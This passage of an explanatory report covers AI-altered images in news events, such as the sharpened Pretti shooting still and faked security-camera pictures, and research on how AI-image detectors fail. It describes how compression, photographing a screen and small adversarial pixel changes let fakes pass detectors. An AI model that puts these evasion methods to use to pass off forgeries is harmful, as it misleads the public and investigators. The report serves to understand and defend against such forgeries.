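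Some viewers thought they saw a gun in Pretti's hand. Verified footage showed a phone, according to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), and Thompson adds that another agent had already disarmed Pretti by then. The detail mattered because officials had said Pretti posed a threat to officers.

On the other side, Senator Dick Durbin displayed the same picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office admitted the next day that staff had not realised it was altered. A Facebook video of the shooting, which drew 45 million views according to *Computer, Enhance*, showed a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that are not in the original footage. Its creator had labelled it "AI enhanced", which many people probably took to mean "sharper".

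In February 2026 the FBI released doorbell footage of a masked person at the home of Nancy Guthrie, a missing 84-year-old woman in Arizona. X users again asked Grok to generate the person's face, and Gizmodo found others requesting colourised versions and close-ups. In September a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered picture of people linked to a break-in and stopped altering pictures with AI, according to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026). New Zealand police also admitted using AI on a picture they had posted, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* (2026).

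These reports establish that AI sharpening produces false details and that police officers and politicians have passed them on. They are weaker evidence of how many people believed the pictures, because fact-checkers choose images that have already spread widely and view counts include everyone who scrolled past. None of the reports links an altered picture to a wrongful arrest.

### Fakes in the style of a security camera

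Forgers can fake surveillance images without real footage. In October 2026 an X account posted a time-stamped picture that supposedly came from a surveillance camera outside the home of James Talarico, a Texas politician. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) reports that OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture, a hidden mark that shows it came from OpenAI's software. A second detector rated it 99.9 per cent likely to be AI-made. The post called the picture "alleged" and unverified, which let the poster spread it without vouching for it.

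A week later, Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) examined a clip of a bull shark beside a dock in Florida. The creator had labelled it as AI on TikTok and Facebook, and Meta had labelled it on Instagram, but it still needed a fact-check. In India, Anika K's *AI-Generated Image Falsely Shared as CCTV Footage of Sushant Singh Rajput* (2026) reported on an AI image that showed the late actor with other film stars. Lead Stories (2026) also found that a fake police security video drew Facebook users to a mostly Vietnamese-language website during the Guthrie case.

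VnExpress' *5 simple ways to spot a fake AI video* says such videos have surged because grainy pictures help to hide AI's flaws. This is plausible, since garbled lettering or a hand with six fingers is harder to notice in a blurry picture. Viewers also expect poor pictures from a doorbell camera, so poor quality does not make them suspicious. The article suggests treating low resolution as a warning sign because modern phones rarely film that way, but this is little help with security cameras, whose genuine footage often looks just as bad.

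None of these case reports measured whether the grain made the fakes more convincing. The closest test is in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 192 people judged whether pictures were real or AI-made. They saw originals, copies that had passed through social media, and copies that had been printed or displayed and then scanned or photographed. People did worse on the altered copies, and improved significantly after studying a few examples. They worked in a quiet room on a large, sharp screen with no time limit, so people scrolling on a phone would probably do worse. The test did not include pictures that looked like security camera footage.

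### Compression and the detectors

Software that recognises AI-made pictures often relies on faint patterns that image generators leave in the finest detail. JPEG compression, which almost every website applies, shrinks files partly by storing fine detail less exactly. Its quality setting runs up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on twenty sets of pictures at five quality settings. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on AI-made ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

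| Detector | Quality 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 |

GAPL lost more than 16 points, while CuRe lost only 2.4. Under Gaussian blur, CuRe lost only about 2.5 points. CuRe is the researchers' own detector, which is a reason for some caution, but the result suggests that not every method has this weakness.

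Other results depend on the detector and the pictures. In *DailyBench* (2026), blur substantially harmed detectors that rely on fine detail, and a detector designed to avoid this still reached only 73.8 per cent on pictures from the generator SD3.5 at quality 50. *TextRich* (2026) tested the NPR detector on text-heavy pictures such as posters and screenshots. Blur made almost no difference and may have helped slightly, while JPEG compression did the most harm. The AI-made pictures in that collection were PNGs, which lose no detail, and some of the real ones were JPEGs. The detector may therefore have been partly recognising the file format, a clue that compressing everything would remove.

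The hardest recent test is in *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched real photos with pictures from 42 image generators, then put them through random chains of blur, compression, noise and other processing, as happens to pictures online. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real photo. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the hardest processed pictures, the best ready-made detector scored 0.550, and the best detector trained on the researchers' own collection scored 0.752. On an easier set, the detector DIRE, also trained on that collection, fell from 0.973 on clean pictures to 0.779 on processed ones.

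Gushchin and colleagues found that the loss came largely from real photos that detectors marked as fake. For news this may be the more harmful error, because real photos are far more common. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made, and its detector catches 90 of those. If it wrongly marks 5 per cent of the 900 real ones, a third of its warnings are false. If processing raises that rate to 30 per cent, three quarters are false, and each false warning could help somebody dismiss a real photo.

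### A photograph of a screen

The simplest way to weaken a detector is to display a fake on a screen and photograph it, much as an officer photographed the restaurant footage before the search that named Robert Dillon. This is close to a physical degradation attack, except that the attacker uses their own camera.

Li, Wang and colleagues split 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-made pictures equally among four such methods: scanning a print, photographing a print, photographing a screen and photographing a projection. They also sent the pictures through messaging and social media services two to six times. The table gives the percentage of AI-made pictures that four of their 17 detectors recognised.

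| Detector | Original files | After social media | After printing or display and recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| DNF | 90.6 | 91.0 | 0.05 |

Sixteen of the 17 detectors recognised fewer fakes after recapture. DNF still classified 99.98 per cent of real pictures correctly, but only because it labelled almost every picture real. That label is correct in one sense, since a photo of a screen is a genuine photograph, and the second camera's noise probably hides the generator's traces. The results for AIDE, which also analyses image content, barely changed.

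Sharing images on social media had little effect on the four detectors in the table, but it lowered the score of another, SAFE, by 97 percentage points. A fact-checker therefore can't tell from a detector's good score on clean files how it will do on a picture from a messaging app. These detectors date from early 2025 or before. The recapture figures combine all four methods, so they do not show how much of the damage comes from photographing a screen alone.

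Li, Wang and colleagues also tested ten general AI models. GPT-4o beat 16 of the 17 specialised detectors on the original files, but the general models performed substantially worse after sharing and recapture. The models tested are now old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

### Fakes altered to pass as real

Forgers can also change a fake deliberately instead of leaving it to wear and tear. In August 2026 Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that work without any training on labelled pictures. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, a program that squeezes a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures from its own generator more exactly than real photos, so the detector calculates

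error = d(x, AE(x))

where x is the picture, AE(x) is the rebuilt version and d measures how different the two look. A small error suggests a fake.

These detectors treat a low error as a sign that an image is fake. If a typical fake has an error of 0.02 and a typical photo 0.06, an attacker who knows this can change the fake's pixels very slightly to raise its error to 0.07, and the detector then rates it as more likely to be real than the photo. Demchenko and colleagues tested this attack on three detectors, using 300 fakes and 100 real photos. When they allowed changes of three or four steps on the 255-step brightness scale, all three detectors generally did no better than chance.

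Demchenko and colleagues then compressed or blurred the pictures, as a website might, which lowered the detectors' accuracy on unaltered fakes. Light compression helped the detectors slightly against altered fakes because it disturbed the attacker's changes, but the benefit disappeared as compression increased. The detectors generally still ranked altered fakes as more real than real photos processed the same way. They report AUC rather than the share of fakes that would get past a fixed threshold, so their results are stronger evidence that the attack usually survives compression than they are for any particular pass rate.

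Compression does not always harm detectors of this type. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested two versions of one on 1,500 pictures. The version that scored higher on clean files fell from 0.825 to 0.776 at quality 50. The other, which used a different network to compare each picture with its rebuilt copy, rose from 0.740 to 0.762.

Detectors that learn from labelled pictures are vulnerable too. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to fool UnivFD, cutting its accuracy from 80 to 22 per cent. The same pictures cut the accuracy of RINE, a detector the attack had not used, from 86 to 38 per cent. Two of the six detectors tested scored only about 60 per cent before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose.

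All these alterations are made in the image file and require a computer and some skill. Unlike blur and compression, they do not degrade the picture in a way most viewers would notice. One of the three detectors in the August study has an optional check that became more reliable as the alterations grew stronger. Demchenko and colleagues tested it on only 100 pictures from one generator, but it may be the start of a defence.

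### False records and false claims of tampering

The experiments with sound and light made detectors report objects that were not there, but a person looking at the same blurred frame would usually see a smear. To mislead the public, an attacker would have to make a camera record something false that looks real to people. The laser that laid a coloured stripe over a traffic light suggests how this might happen, because a dashcam recording examined after a collision could seem to show the wrong colour. The camera's digital signature would not expose the trick, since it proves only that nobody changed the file after it was recorded.

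The news reports and fact-checks on the shootings and the Guthrie case describe no attack of this kind. The closest event is in the Guthrie footage, where Fortune (2026) reports that the masked person tried to cover the doorbell camera with a gloved hand and then blocked its view with plants. Blocking a camera hides the scene but does not falsify the footage. The news reports and fact-checks focus on pictures that went viral, so they would probably miss a dispute over tampered footage in a court case or an insurance claim.

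The case reports also include no one who dismissed true footage by claiming that an attacker had interfered with the camera. After Pretti's death, however, some viewers called genuine bystander videos AI fakes, according to *Computer, Enhance*. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that such doubt gives to anyone with something to hide. Claiming that a video is AI-made is easier than claiming that someone attacked the camera with lasers or sound, and far more people would believe it, so there is little reason at present to invent a camera attack.

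### Old photos and false captions

People can mislead others about an event by reusing old or unrelated images, without blur, AI or a camera. After Charlie Kirk's death, users shared a video of a Black man's arrest as the capture of the suspect. Duke (2025), in *Video Of Black Man Being Arrested Does NOT Show Suspect*, traced it to an unrelated arrest in Santa Monica in June. ABC6's *Assassination of Charlie Kirk prompts flood of false and misleading claims online* reports other old videos and photos that people presented as new. On the day of the Minneapolis shooting, posts presented a photo of another woman as Renee Good. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good*, found it in a 2020 Facebook post from the university Good had attended.

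The objection is largely right. The false accusation against Mallinson needed only his name, his photo and a fake news account, and the name Steve Grove might have spread without a picture. Nobody has counted how much of the false material in these cases used AI or degraded images, so the case reports can't show that either is a major cause of misinformation.

But AI sharpening does mislead people whom an old photo with a false caption might not. The sheriff in Utah and Durbin's staff were not trying to deceive anyone. They used pictures that seemed to be better copies of real evidence and kept enough of the true scene to look familiar. The two kinds of falsehood also need different checks. A fact-checker can find the original of a reused photo by searching for the image, as with the 2020 post. A sharpened face has no original, so the fact-checker has to compare it with the blurry frame,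 as Thompson did, which is possible only if somebody has published the footage.
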